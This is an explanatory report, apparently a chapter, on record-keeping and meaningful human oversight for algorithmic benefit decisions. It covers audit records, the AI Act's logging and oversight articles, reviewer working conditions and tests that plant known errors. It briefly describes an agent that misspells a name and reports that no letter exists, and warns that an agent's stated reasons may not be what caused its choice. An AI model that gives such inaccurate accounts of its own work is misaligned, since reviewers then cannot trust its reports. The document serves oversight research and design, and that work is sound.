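The benefits office could keep this record of its April decision:

| What the record holds | Entry |
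|---|---|
| Inputs, with source and date | Claim form, no earnings declared, received 2 May; employer's report to the tax office, €900 for April, dated 4 May and retrieved 6 May; change of bank account, office register, 20 March |
| Documents missing | Payslip; letter about the end of the job |
| System version and settings | Model 3.2; flags scores of 70 or more |
| Output | Score 74 and "stop payment", 8 May |
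| Explanation shown | "Form differs from employer's report. Recent change of bank account." |
| Reviewer's view before seeing the output | "Form and report disagree. Ask for a payslip." A. Jansen, 12 May, 10:02 |
| Final decision | Stop the April benefit. A. Jansen, 12 May, 10:09 |
| Reason for accepting or overriding | "The figure comes from the employer, and nothing in the file explains the difference." |
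| Time spent | File open for 9 minutes |
| Effect | Payment stopped and notice sent 12 May; objections possible until 23 June |

An appeals official who had only the log would learn just that Jansen had agreed with the software. The fuller record shows that Jansen first wanted a payslip and dropped the idea after seeing the recommendation. This doesn't prove that the recommendation changed Jansen's mind, but the official knows what to ask Jansen and which document to get. If the payslip shows that the claimant earned the €900 in March, the office can restore her payment.

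The record has to preserve the figure that the office used. If it only links to the tax office's live register, and the tax office corrects it in June, the link will lead to a number that Jansen never saw. *Decision Provenance* (2018) recommends recording where data came from, how the organisation processed it, how the system was configured and what staff did. The office should also keep the exact explanation shown on Jansen's screen, since a newer explanation method could produce different factors for the same case.

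Reviewers should give a reason both when they accept the output and when they override it. If only overriding requires a reason, accepting becomes the quicker way to close a file. Asking reviewers for a first view takes extra time, so the office might do it for a random tenth of the flags, which would still give about 100 comparisons a year. Time spent is the weakest item in the record, because a file can be open without anyone reading it.

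Some facts, such as who approved version 3.2 of a system and on what test results, apply to hundreds of decisions. They belong in a shared register that each decision record refers to. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping such approvals, with their reasons and limits, in the same trail as the technical changes. Otherwise, investigators have to piece the history together from configuration files and emails.

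### Reasons written later or by software

A reviewer who writes down their reasons after a claimant objects knows the decision is being challenged. They may sincerely remember a more careful review than they carried out, or look for the best available defence. Reviewers should therefore record their reasons before the decision takes effect. They can add to the record later, as long as each addition is dated and the original entry stays in place.

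Software can show whether a record has been changed since it was written. One common method gives each entry a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes an entry, its code and all the codes after it no longer match. A person who controls the system could recalculate them all, so somebody outside the office should hold a copy of the latest code.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 100 people who work with algorithmic systems. One described colleagues who changed records in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed them back after the audit. The codes would reveal such a change, but they can't reveal that an entry was false when the reviewer first wrote it.

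Reasons drafted by a language model are harder to detect. Suppose the software recommends stopping a payment and also fills in the reason box, and the reviewer clicks "confirm". The record then contains a fluent, specific reason beside the reviewer's name, although the reviewer may not have considered the case at all. The notice to the claimant may repeat this reason as if it were the reviewer's own.

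Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical case in which software drafts visit notes and follow-up plans that clinicians can accept, edit or overwrite. Months later, the safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results received late follow-up, often after visits where the clinician had used the software. To find out whether the drafts contributed, investigators would need to know, among other things, how often clinicians accepted them with few changes.

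The benefits office should keep both the draft and the final text, and mark which words came from software. An unchanged draft doesn't show whether the reviewer checked it, since a careful reviewer may have left it unchanged because they agreed with it. It is safer to have reviewers write their reason first and let the software correct only the language. The reason can be as short as "Payslip is for March, not April."

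### Records for language models and agents

An auditor can check a scorecard's old result by adding up the points again, but rerunning a language model on the same case may give a different answer. If a model classes a claim as irregular in 70% of runs, an auditor who reruns a claim recorded as irregular has a 30% chance of getting the opposite result, even though the record is accurate. The office therefore has to store the text the reviewer saw. If it ran the model ten times before deciding, it should also record the split, such as seven to three, which the reviewer would want to know.

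Providers also update and retire the models they host, as ethical.institute's *Principle 04* points out, so a customer who hasn't fixed the version can end up with a different system without changing anything. The record needs to include the exact model version, the full instructions given to the model, the documents it received, and the settings that control how varied its answers are. If the provider won't disclose the version, the office can at least record the date and regularly run a fixed set of test cases to detect changes.

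Agents are systems that carry out several steps on their own, choosing each step as they go. In the benefits office, an agent might search the document archive for a letter ending the claimant's job, find nothing because it misspelled her name, and report that no letter exists. A reviewer who sees only the report can't discover the mistake, so the record has to include the search, with the name as the agent typed it.

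*Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) proposes that an agent record, for each choice it makes, the relevant facts, the options it considered, the one it took and why, and the results it observed. The proposal does not specify how detailed the records should be or who decides what is relevant. If an agent takes 20 steps for each of the office's 1,000 flagged claims, it produces 20,000 entries a year, far more than an auditor could read. An index of the choices and of the searches that found nothing would make the records easier to use.

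The agent's stated reason for a choice may not be what led to it, so the office should record the statement as text the agent produced, not as the cause of the choice.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. This duty starts on the same dates as the Act's other high-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*, which means 2 December 2027 for a welfare system. Article 26(6)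 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, according to guidance from aai-institute.

These articles concern what the system did. They do not require a record of a reviewer's reasons, so the benefits office could comply fully by keeping the four-line log of Jansen's decision.

Six months is also short for a record that someone may need in a dispute. CK's dispute with Dun & Bradstreet lasted more than five years. The office should keep the record of a decision at least until the deadlines for objections and appeals have passed and any case has ended. If the supplier stores the logs, the contract should give the office access for the same period.

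The technical standards meant to fill in the details of the logging duties are not finished. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, went out for comment in May 2026. According to the German technology association VDE, the draft covers how to choose the events to log, which events deployers need for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it at that stage in September. The European version is planned for publication on 14 June 2027, according to iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, which would leave suppliers less than six months before the duties start.

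### The reconstruction test

The simplest way to find out whether records are good enough is to have an outsider use them. The office draws a random sample of closed decisions and gives the outsider only the records, without access to the reviewers. For each decision, the outsider writes down who or what judged, on which information, for which reasons and with what effect. A second person compares these four answers with the full file. The decision fails the test if the outsider had to guess at any answer or got one wrong.

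Suppose the outsider succeeds with all 60 decisions in the sample. If f is the true share of decisions that nobody could rebuild, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − f)⁶⁰. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − f)⁶⁰ = 0.05

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The office can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 3/60, or 5%. With one failure among the 60, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

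Even after a perfect result, up to 49 of the 1,000 reviewed decisions could be impossible to rebuild, and they might be concentrated in one kind of case. If only 30 of the 1,000 decisions involved an agent, a sample of 60 would contain about two of them, so the office should test those decisions separately. The 9,000 unflagged claims also need their own sample. Nobody reviewed them, so the outsider only has to rebuild the inputs, the version, the score and the threshold.

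A stock phrase such as "I have considered all relevant information and agree" should count as a failure, because it would fit any file. To check for less obvious ones, the office can remove the reasons from ten records and ask the outsider to match each one to its file. Guessing would produce one correct match on average. A language model can insert details from the file, so reasons drafted by software could pass easily. The office should therefore run the test only on words that reviewers wrote themselves.

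A decision can pass the reconstruction test and still be bad. An outsider could work out from the records that a reviewer stopped a payment because of the claimant's postcode, and the office would then know the decision was improper. Staff may also write whatever they expect the outsider to look for. Comparing a few records with the log and the original documents makes this harder, but no record can prove what somebody was thinking.

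### What detailed records cost

Records of how reviewers work can also be used to monitor them. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations used records to monitor or improve staff performance. Twenty-three of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". But 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. The researchers recruited respondents online from many sectors, and most had five years' experience or less, so the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen in a benefits office.

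If managers rank reviewers by time spent, some reviewers will leave files open longer than they need to. If they discipline Jansen for first wanting a payslip, other reviewers will make sure their first view matches the recommendation. The office can reduce this risk by using the records mainly to examine the process, with names removed, and by setting rules in advance for when a manager may look at one person's entries. It can't promise that managers will never look at them, because a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is taking away people's income.

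Record-keeping also puts claimants at risk, because the records describe their earnings, debts and illnesses. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm people if they leak and could attract police interest, and that marginalised people face the greatest risk. They also warn against recording everything, because investigators may then be unable to find what matters. For the April decision, the office needs the €900 figure, its source and its date, but not a copy of the claimant's whole tax file. It should log who opens the record and set a deletion date, which it can postpone if she appeals.

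## Placing human control where it can change the result

The record of the April decision shows that A. Jansen stopped the payment, but not whether Jansen could have done anything else. A reviewer with too many files, no payslip and a manager who dislikes overrides can leave a complete record of a decision they hardly controlled. An assessor therefore has to find out whether people could have changed the result, and whether the office placed them at the steps where a change matters.

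### From weapons to welfare offices

People demanded meaningful human control over weapons partly because they feared a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody can properly answer for it. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, note that researchers have since applied the idea to automated vehicles, surgical robots, medical diagnosis and content moderation. A similar responsibility gap can open in the benefits office, where the supplier built the model for many customers, the manager chose the threshold to suit staffing, and the reviewer trusted the flag.

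Researchers often disagree about what makes human control meaningful. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that people and software together respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. Similarly, someone who accepts every job offer that pays more, whatever the work, tracks money.

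In the benefits office, the relevant reason for stopping a payment is that the claimant is not entitled to it. A reviewer who approves every flag stops every flagged payment, whether or not the claimant is entitled to it, while the careful reviewer's decisions vary with entitlement. An assessor can test tracking on a single case by changing one fact in a copy of the file and putting it through the whole process, including the reviewer. The result should change if a payslip dates the €900 to March, but not if the claimant has a new bank account.

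Tracking does not require a person to be involved in every case. Software that applies a clear rule to accurate facts responds to the right reason even if nobody reviews the case. Without any review, the office's model would stop 62.5% of irregular claims and about 5% of claims that are in order, so it tracks entitlement to some extent.

Tracing means that the system's behaviour and possible effects lead back to at least one designer or user who understands both the technology and what is morally at stake. Suppose the supplier knows how the model works but not the Benefits Act, while Jansen knows the Act but does not know why a change of bank account raises the score. If nobody else understands enough of both, tracing fails, even though the records name everyone involved and let an outsider find who made the judgment.

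### Four properties for designers

Critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined and too abstract to guide designers. In response, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, including van den Hoven, derived four properties from the two conditions. They did this through discussion among engineers, philosophers and designers, and did not test whether systems with these properties produce better decisions.

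| Property | What it might require of the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral domain of use and stays within it | A list of the claims that the model may flag and those it must leave to people, such as claims from people in hospital |
| People and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits | One meaning of "irregular" for the supplier, the training data and the reviewers |
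| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | Reviewers who can obtain a payslip and clear a flag |
| The system's actions are explicitly linked to people who are aware of their responsibility | A manager who realises that the threshold of 70 decides whose file gets opened, and a record of that choice |

The moral domain of use extends an idea from the car industry, where engineers specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can drive safely. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also ask where a system ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can injure a person, but people ought to use it on nails. The researchers accept that the boundary will stay blurred because people disagree about morals, and that the system should sometimes not be used at all.

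The property about ability and authority can be written as a chain:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they are able to control. In one of the group's examples, software scores recorded job interviews by the applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. A manager has the final say on hiring but signs off the software's recommendations without assessing anyone, so the manager's authority exceeds their ability to control the decision. The employer could fix this by giving the manager the time and material to assess applicants, or by passing the decision to someone who has both. Declaring the manager less responsible instead would reopen the responsibility gap.

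### What the reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask more narrowly when a person who supervises a system reduces the risks it creates. They give four conditions, which are easy to apply to the reviewer in the benefits office.

| Condition | What it means | How the reviewer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Some action open to the person would really change the result | The software has already suspended the payment |
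| Epistemic access | The person knows enough to notice the risk and choose a remedy | The screen shows a score of 74 and the file has no payslip |
| Self-control | The person can decide on an action and carry it out | It is the fortieth file of the day and the reviewer can no longer concentrate |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk, with proper regard for everyone's interests | The reviewer's bonus depends on the number of payments stopped |

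According to Sterz and colleagues, someone who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. An office that deprives reviewers of the facts they need therefore makes them less effective and loses its grounds for blaming them.

All four conditions are necessary, so training can't compensate for an override button that does nothing. The conditions also help an assessor find out why human control is failing. Two reviewers may both approve every flag, one because the files lack payslips and the other because their bonus encourages it. Their approval rates would be the same, but the first office needs to get more documents and the second needs to change how it pays reviewers. An assessor can sit next to a reviewer, ask them to clear a flag they think is wrong, and see whether the software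 allows it, which documents the reviewer can open, and whom they have to tell.

The conditions don't specify how effective human control must be. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and say the required level depends on the context. Two assessors could accept the whole theory and still disagree about whether nine minutes was long enough to review Jansen's file. Only a test of how many errors reviewers catch would help them decide.

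Whether a reviewer has fitting intentions depends on the organisation as well as on the reviewer's character. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more inclined to follow a system designed to be fair than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Under Robodebt, many employees processed debt notices without properly reviewing them, because their targets were based on the number of notices.

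### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
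- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

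Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these provisions, but describe the list as a loose collection. It mixes concrete requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limits. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or lack of motivation, and it barely covers intentions. It includes the interpretation of outputs but leaves out inputs. Jansen could interpret a score of 74 correctly and still not realise that the bakery had reported March wages for April.

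Technical standards should eventually make the requirements more precise. A provider that follows them will be presumed to comply, but the courts will ultimately decide whether its oversight is effective. Until then, an office that can show what its reviewers know, can do and actually change will have a better defence than one that can only show that reviewers have a button to press.

### Choosing the critical points

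An office can't put an attentive person at every step, so it has to choose. Four features make a step critical.

When assessing severity, the office should consider the worst plausible effect on one person. Errors that cost claimants €20 on average may include one that leaves a family unable to pay its rent.

**Reversibility.** Paying the money back does not undo an eviction, so the person has to decide before the effect begins.

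Some rules require officials to use discretion, for example in deciding whether a claimant had a "good reason" for submitting a form late. One sign of such a rule is that two competent officials could reasonably disagree about how to apply it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advises that the more a decision relies on human insight, experience or tailoring to the individual, the less suitable it is for an algorithm alone.

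A model learns from past cases and may fail on a case unlike them. The Dutch authority gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. Software may draw the wrong conclusion from the empty field, but an official can find out why it is empty.

A person should decide when an error would be severe and hard to reverse, or when the decision involves discretion and significantly affects someone. Unfamiliar cases should also go to a person unless little depends on them. An automatic request for a payslip usually meets none of these conditions, though the Dutch authority warns that further inquiries can themselves be a heavy burden on people.

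Unfamiliar cases are the hardest to identify because the software may not detect them. EDPS lists the belief that systems will hand over such cases automatically as a flawed assumption about oversight, so someone has to build the handover. A low confidence score can be one trigger, but a model can also give a wrong answer a high score when a claim is unlike any in its training data. The office should add triggers that don't depend on the score, such as an empty field, a value outside the range in the training data, or two records that conflict.

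Sterz and colleagues mention a more formal method called conformal prediction. Instead of a single answer, the software produces a set of possible answers C(X) for a case with facts X, and the method guarantees that

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where Y is the true answer and α is an error rate chosen in advance. If the set contains one answer, the software decides. If it contains more, a person does.

Suppose the benefits office chooses α = 0.05. Of its 10,000 claims, 8,000 get a single answer, "in order" or "irregular", and 2,000 get both. The guarantee allows about 500 sets that leave out the correct answer. A set with both answers can't leave it out, so all 500 could be among the 8,000 claims that no person sees, where the error rate could be as high as 6.25%. The guarantee is also only an average over claims like those used to set up the method. It doesn't cover new kinds of claimants, and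 it counts all errors equally, however serious they are. The office should use the method to find uncertain cases and still have a person decide before anyone's income stops.

Some critical points affect many cases at once. Raising the threshold from 70 to 80 changed what happened to 400 claims, more than most reviewers affect in a year, but a manager could do it in a minute. Such a change should require approval from someone who knows its effects.

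A critical point also has to be one where a person can improve the decision. If reviewers can't tell right flags from wrong ones even with enough time and all the documents, requiring another reviewer's signature will not help. The office then needs better facts, or should not let the software influence that step.

### Who checks, when and how often

Suppose a careful check of a flag takes half an hour. With the same reviewer as before, three arrangements would give these results for the 1,000 flags:

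| Arrangement | Reviewers' time a year | Wrong stops that remain | Right stops that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks every flag before payment stops | 500 hours | 100 | 450 |
| One reviewer checks a random 10% after payment stops | 50 hours | 460 | 495 |
| A second reviewer also checks every proposed stop | 775 hours | 20 | 405 |

**Requiring a reviewer's approval in every case** protects everyone the software flags, as long as the reviewer stays alert. Staying alert is easier in this office, where half of the flags are wrong, than in one where a reviewer finds a mistake once in 100 files. The EDPS warns that vigilance declines when failures are rare. A reviewer's approval is therefore likely to become a weaker safeguard as the software improves.

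**Approval at checkpoints** limits human decisions to the steps that matter. Singapore's January 2026 governance framework for AI agents uses this approach, which suits agents because they take so many steps. If a reviewer in the benefits office spent a minute approving each of an agent's 20,000 steps a year, the work would take 333 hours. With three checkpoints per claim, the same hours would allow almost seven minutes for each approval.

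An early mistake can look like an established fact by the time it reaches the checkpoint, as with the agent's failed search for a misspelled name. The checkpoint should therefore show the searches behind the facts that matter most.

**Sampling** takes little effort and works well for learning how often a process goes wrong, but it protects individuals poorly. In the table, all 500 wrongly flagged claimants lose their payments at first and only 40 get them back. EDPS adds that samples can miss errors that affect particular groups, and recommends representative samples, with more frequent checks where risk is high or confidence is low. Sampling is sensible for the 9,000 claims that the office pays automatically, since an error there usually costs a claimant nothing.

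**A second reviewer** can work in sequence, by checking the first reviewer's decision, or in parallel, by judging the case without knowing that decision. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends independent review by more than one person for decisions with legal effects or a high impact, including the withdrawal of funds. It also calls for a written procedure for settling disagreements.

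The figure of 20 wrong stops assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Each accepts 20% of the 500 wrong flags, so both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 20. But suppose half of the first reviewer's 100 mistakes come from facts missing from the file. The second reviewer will make those 50 mistakes too. The first reviewer's other 50 mistakes come from the remaining 450 wrong flags, a rate of one in nine. At that rate, the second reviewer would repeat about six of them, which makes 56 wrong stops in total. A second reviewer who reads the same incomplete file therefore catches fewer mistakes than the first calculation implies, and each reviewer may also check less carefully because the other is there.

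For the benefits office, the best combination is probably to have one reviewer carefully check each case before payments are stopped, have a second reviewer check the cases where someone could lose their home, and check a sample of the automatic payments. The second reviewer should be able to ask for new documents, because they can't find out what is missing from a file by rereading it.

### Working conditions

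The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on human intervention in July 2025. Its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) explains that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result even if a person is formally involved. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance calls for reviewers to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, and to know enough about AI. Many of the practical examples in the March consultation draft agree with the EDPS's advice.

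The Dutch authority sets no minimum review time, because the right amount depends on the decision. An office can work out its own minimum by timing careful reviewers on a sample of files. If a proper check takes half an hour, six and a half hours of reviewing is enough for 13 files. A target of 40 would leave less than ten minutes for each. The EDPS suggests capping the workload per shift and giving reviewers no other tasks during oversight. Reviewers must also be able to put a file aside while they wait for a payslip, or they will decide without it.

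Military decision support software built for speed can propose in an hour the targets or courses of action that a staff once took a day to prepare. If the number of officers stays the same, each proposal gets a small fraction of the attention it once did. Delay can also lead to deaths, so a commander can't simply postpone the decision. EDPS cites aviation research that found time pressure can worsen automation bias. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recalls the American warship USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian passenger aircraft in 1988 after misjudging its movements. The screen did not show the movements clearly, so people had to compare figures and calculate in their heads or on scrap paper. The crew had full authority to hold fire, but that was of little use without a clear picture of the situation. When people can't take more time to judge, they have to exercise much of their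 control beforehand, by limiting what the system may propose and where.

Reviewers need training in the law, the software's limits and some basic statistics. EDPS recommends including cases in which the system failed, since research suggests that this reduces automation bias. The Dutch authority suggests using a team if no one person can master both the subject and the software. Jansen could then ask a colleague why a new bank account raises the score. Training goes out of date when the model changes, so the office should review the training with every update.

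**Authority.** A reviewer may be formally allowed to disagree with a system but not know how to override it. In one of the Dutch authority's examples, a manager immediately sees that an alert about an underperforming employee concerns the wrong person, but nobody has ever explained how to correct the system. Fear of punishment can also keep reviewers from overriding. Sterz and colleagues point out that some reviewers will accept outputs they doubt if they must file a report for every override. The EDPS also recommends that reviewers be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a general fault.

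**Interface.** A red risk score suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and a score of 0.5 means little without an explanation and a comparison. The Dutch authority notes that if the software sorts files by town, people in Amsterdam may face more scrutiny than people in Zoetermeer because reviewers reach them first. To keep the work from becoming routine, the authority suggests mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select. The screen should also let the reviewer correct a fact, because Jansen can't move the €900 to March if the only choices are "accept" and "reject".

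Reviewers who see a score early anchor on it and then tend to notice the facts that fit it. The remedy is to have them form a view before the software shows its output. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first partly counters the effect, although those people like the system less. This approach also takes longer and is unsuitable for emergencies.

It also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will keep their first view. Jansen, for example, planned to ask for a payslip but dropped the plan. The office could require that whenever a reviewer abandons their first view without new evidence, a colleague who has seen neither that view nor the output decides the case. Under that rule, someone would probably have asked for the payslip.

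### Poland's job-seeker profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much support they received. Advisers who met the job seekers could override the algorithm's choice, but the EDPS uses the case to show that this power made little difference in practice.

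The advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when or how to override a category. The way the system presented its results also made it hard to see whether a result was right for a particular person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

In terms of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, the advisers had limited epistemic access, and a manager's ban took away the causal power that the rules still gave them. Heavy workloads and pressure from above probably weakened their self-control and intentions too. Fixing any one of these problems would not have been enough. Training, for example, would have taught advisers to spot wrong categories, but the ban would still have stopped them from making changes.

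The case also shows why an assessor should look beyond the job description. Better sources are the local instructions, the workload figures and the advisers themselves, preferably interviewed without their manager present. The assessor might ask an adviser who has never overridden a category what would happen if they did so tomorrow.

### Does oversight protect people or the system?

Even good working conditions for reviewers don't answer the objection that oversight rules can do harm by making bad systems acceptable. In a 2022 article, Ben Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world and argued that they rely on people to provide oversight that the evidence does not show they can provide. Having a reviewer then gives a flawed system unearned legitimacy. An agency can answer every criticism of its model by saying that a human makes the final decision. In the EU, it also has a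 legal incentive to say so, since meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR.

A reviewer can become what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EDPS recounts the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, but investigators also found that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers, whose job was mostly to watch a car drive itself, were paying attention.

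People who have to run such processes share this worry. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), which summarises responses to the Dutch consultation, says several respondents asked how to keep responsibility for the whole process from falling on the reviewer. The benefits office has the same problem. Its better notice helps the claimant by naming A. Jansen, but it does not name the manager who chose the threshold or the person who approved the software. If the decision proves wrong, the claimant has only Jansen's name. An office that names its reviewers should therefore also publish who is responsible for the system, and investigate why an error got through before it disciplines anyone.

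Johann Laux accepts that overseers can be incompetent, biased or self-interested, and proposes to build institutions on that assumption. He draws on the idea that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust, for instance through courts and limited terms of office. EDPS sets out his six principles, which the benefits office could apply as follows:

- **Justification:** it publishes its reasons for using the model and what it expects to achieve.
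- **Periodic mandates:** it rotates the people who audit the reviewers.
- **Collective decisions:** it doesn't leave oversight to one person.
- **Limited competence:** it gives each overseer a narrow task, so that nobody controls the whole process.
- **Accountability in law:** claimants can take its decisions, and its oversight, to court.
- **Transparency:** it discloses how oversight works and the results of tests of its reviewers.

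Requiring an office to publish how many errors its reviewers catch answers part of Green's objection, because the office can't then use their mere presence as a defence. Green also favours institutional oversight and wants evidence that people can do the job before a policy relies on them, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Sterz and colleagues caution against giving up on reviewers, since operators have caught a system's errors in documented cases.

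Laux's principles are less convincing against a bias that everyone in the organisation shares. Rotating auditors and adding reviewers achieve little if all of them assume that claimants are probably cheating, and the EDPS cites a study suggesting that such norms could defeat the approach. In such cases, courts and outside auditors are a better safeguard than more internal reviewers. Laux does not claim that his scheme would eliminate the risks of AI systems.

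Human control does not make up for a system that doesn't work. EDPS considers a system that often needs human intervention to avoid harm not ready for use. The benefits office's system may be such a case, since the careful reviewer clears 45% of its flags, but that depends on what the flags are for. A model that is right half of the time may be useful for choosing which 1,000 files to open, because only 8% of all claims are irregular. But the same output is wrong too often for any office to show it to a reviewer as a recommendation to stop someone's income. The office could keep the model and remove the words "stop payment" from the screen.

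## Measuring whether reviewers catch the system's errors

Reviewers who have the time, documents and authority to change a result may still miss the system's mistakes. To find out whether they do, an office has to measure how many wrong outputs its reviewers correct and how many right ones they change by mistake. The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't separate these two kinds of change.

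### What an override rate can show

Suppose a new team at the benefits office overturns 60 of the model's 1,000 flags in a year, an override rate of 6%. As before, 500 of the flags are wrong. If all 60 overturned flags were wrong, the team has caught 12% of the errors without overturning any correct flags. But it may instead have overturned 30 wrong flags and 30 correct ones, which is about what it would achieve by choosing 60 flags at random.

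Let p be the share of flags that are right, c the share of wrong flags that reviewers overturn, and m the share of right flags that they overturn by mistake. Then

override rate = (1 − p) × c + p × m.

With p = 0.5 and an override rate of 0.06, c and m must add up to 0.12. Many combinations fit:

| Wrong flags overturned | Right flags overturned | People who wrongly lose their payment | Share of stops that are right |
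|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (12%) | 0 | 440 | 53% |
| 50 (10%) | 10 (2%) | 450 | 52% |
| 30 (6%) | 30 (6%) | 470 | 50% |
| 0 | 60 (12%) | 500 | 47% |

However, c can't be higher than the override rate divided by 1 − p. An office that knows half of its flags are wrong can therefore tell that this team misses at least 440 of the wrong ones. If the model were right 94% of the time, the same 6% override rate could mean that the team had caught every error.

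A high override rate is no more reliable a sign of good reviewing. The careful reviewer overturned 45% of the flags and left 100 people wrongly without their benefit. Someone who cleared 45% of the files at random would leave 275. If a manager set a target for overrides, reviewers could meet it by clearing whichever files were quickest to close.

### VioGén's 95%

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely she is to suffer further violence. An officer fills in a questionnaire, and software converts the answers into one of five risk levels, which guide how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in greater danger. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the software's rating in 95% of cases.

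Officers who leave 95% of the software's ratings unchanged may still be thinking for themselves. They change 50 of every 1,000 ratings, which could correct every error if the software gets 50 wrong, but at most a quarter of the errors if it gets 200 wrong. The 95% figure is good evidence that the software's rating settles most cases in practice, which is a strong reason to find out how often the rating is wrong and whether officers notice.

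It is difficult to know which risk ratings were wrong, because an attack can follow a correct low rating, and police protection can prevent one after a correct high rating. An assessor could avoid both problems by testing whether officers catch factual mistakes. In some closed cases, for instance, the woman's statement might mention a threat with a knife while the questionnaire records no weapon. The assessor could give such cases to officers and count how many notice that the rating rests on a false answer.

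### Planting errors with known answers

In a seeded-error test, an office mixes cases where the system's output is known to be wrong into reviewers' work to see how many they catch. It should also include cases where the output is known to be right, since a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every error.

The benefits office could take 200 closed files that it has since investigated fully, 100 flagged wrongly and 100 flagged correctly. It could then change the names and dates and add the files to the ordinary queue over several months. Suppose reviewers overturn 10 of the 100 wrong flags and 2 of the 100 correct ones. The office would estimate that reviewers catch 10% of wrong flags (95% interval about 5.5% to 17%) and mistakenly overturn 2% of correct ones (95% interval about 0.6% to 7%).

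At these rates, reviewers would overturn 50 of the year's 500 wrong flags and 10 of its 500 right ones. The other 450 wrong flags would stand, and precision would rise only from 50% to about 52% (490 of 940). Even if the true catch rate were 17%, about 415 people would wrongly lose their payments. The total of 60 overrides matches the number the team actually made that year, which suggests that the reviewers treated the planted files much like any others.

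Each test file has to contain only what a reviewer would have seen at the time, without, for example, a payslip that the claimant sent in later with her objection. A reviewer can then discover some errors only by asking for a document, so whoever runs the test must be ready to supply it. Where it can, the office should choose the errors from a full investigation of randomly selected flags. Errors found through appeals are probably more obvious than the rest, because somebody noticed them.

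Planted cases must not affect real people, so the software must intercept them before a letter goes out or a payment stops. It must also keep them out of the office's statistics and the model's training data. Reviewers should know that the office runs such tests, but not which files are planted. If a careful check takes half an hour, 200 planted files add 100 hours to the 500 needed for the year's flags.

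### Fake weapons in real luggage

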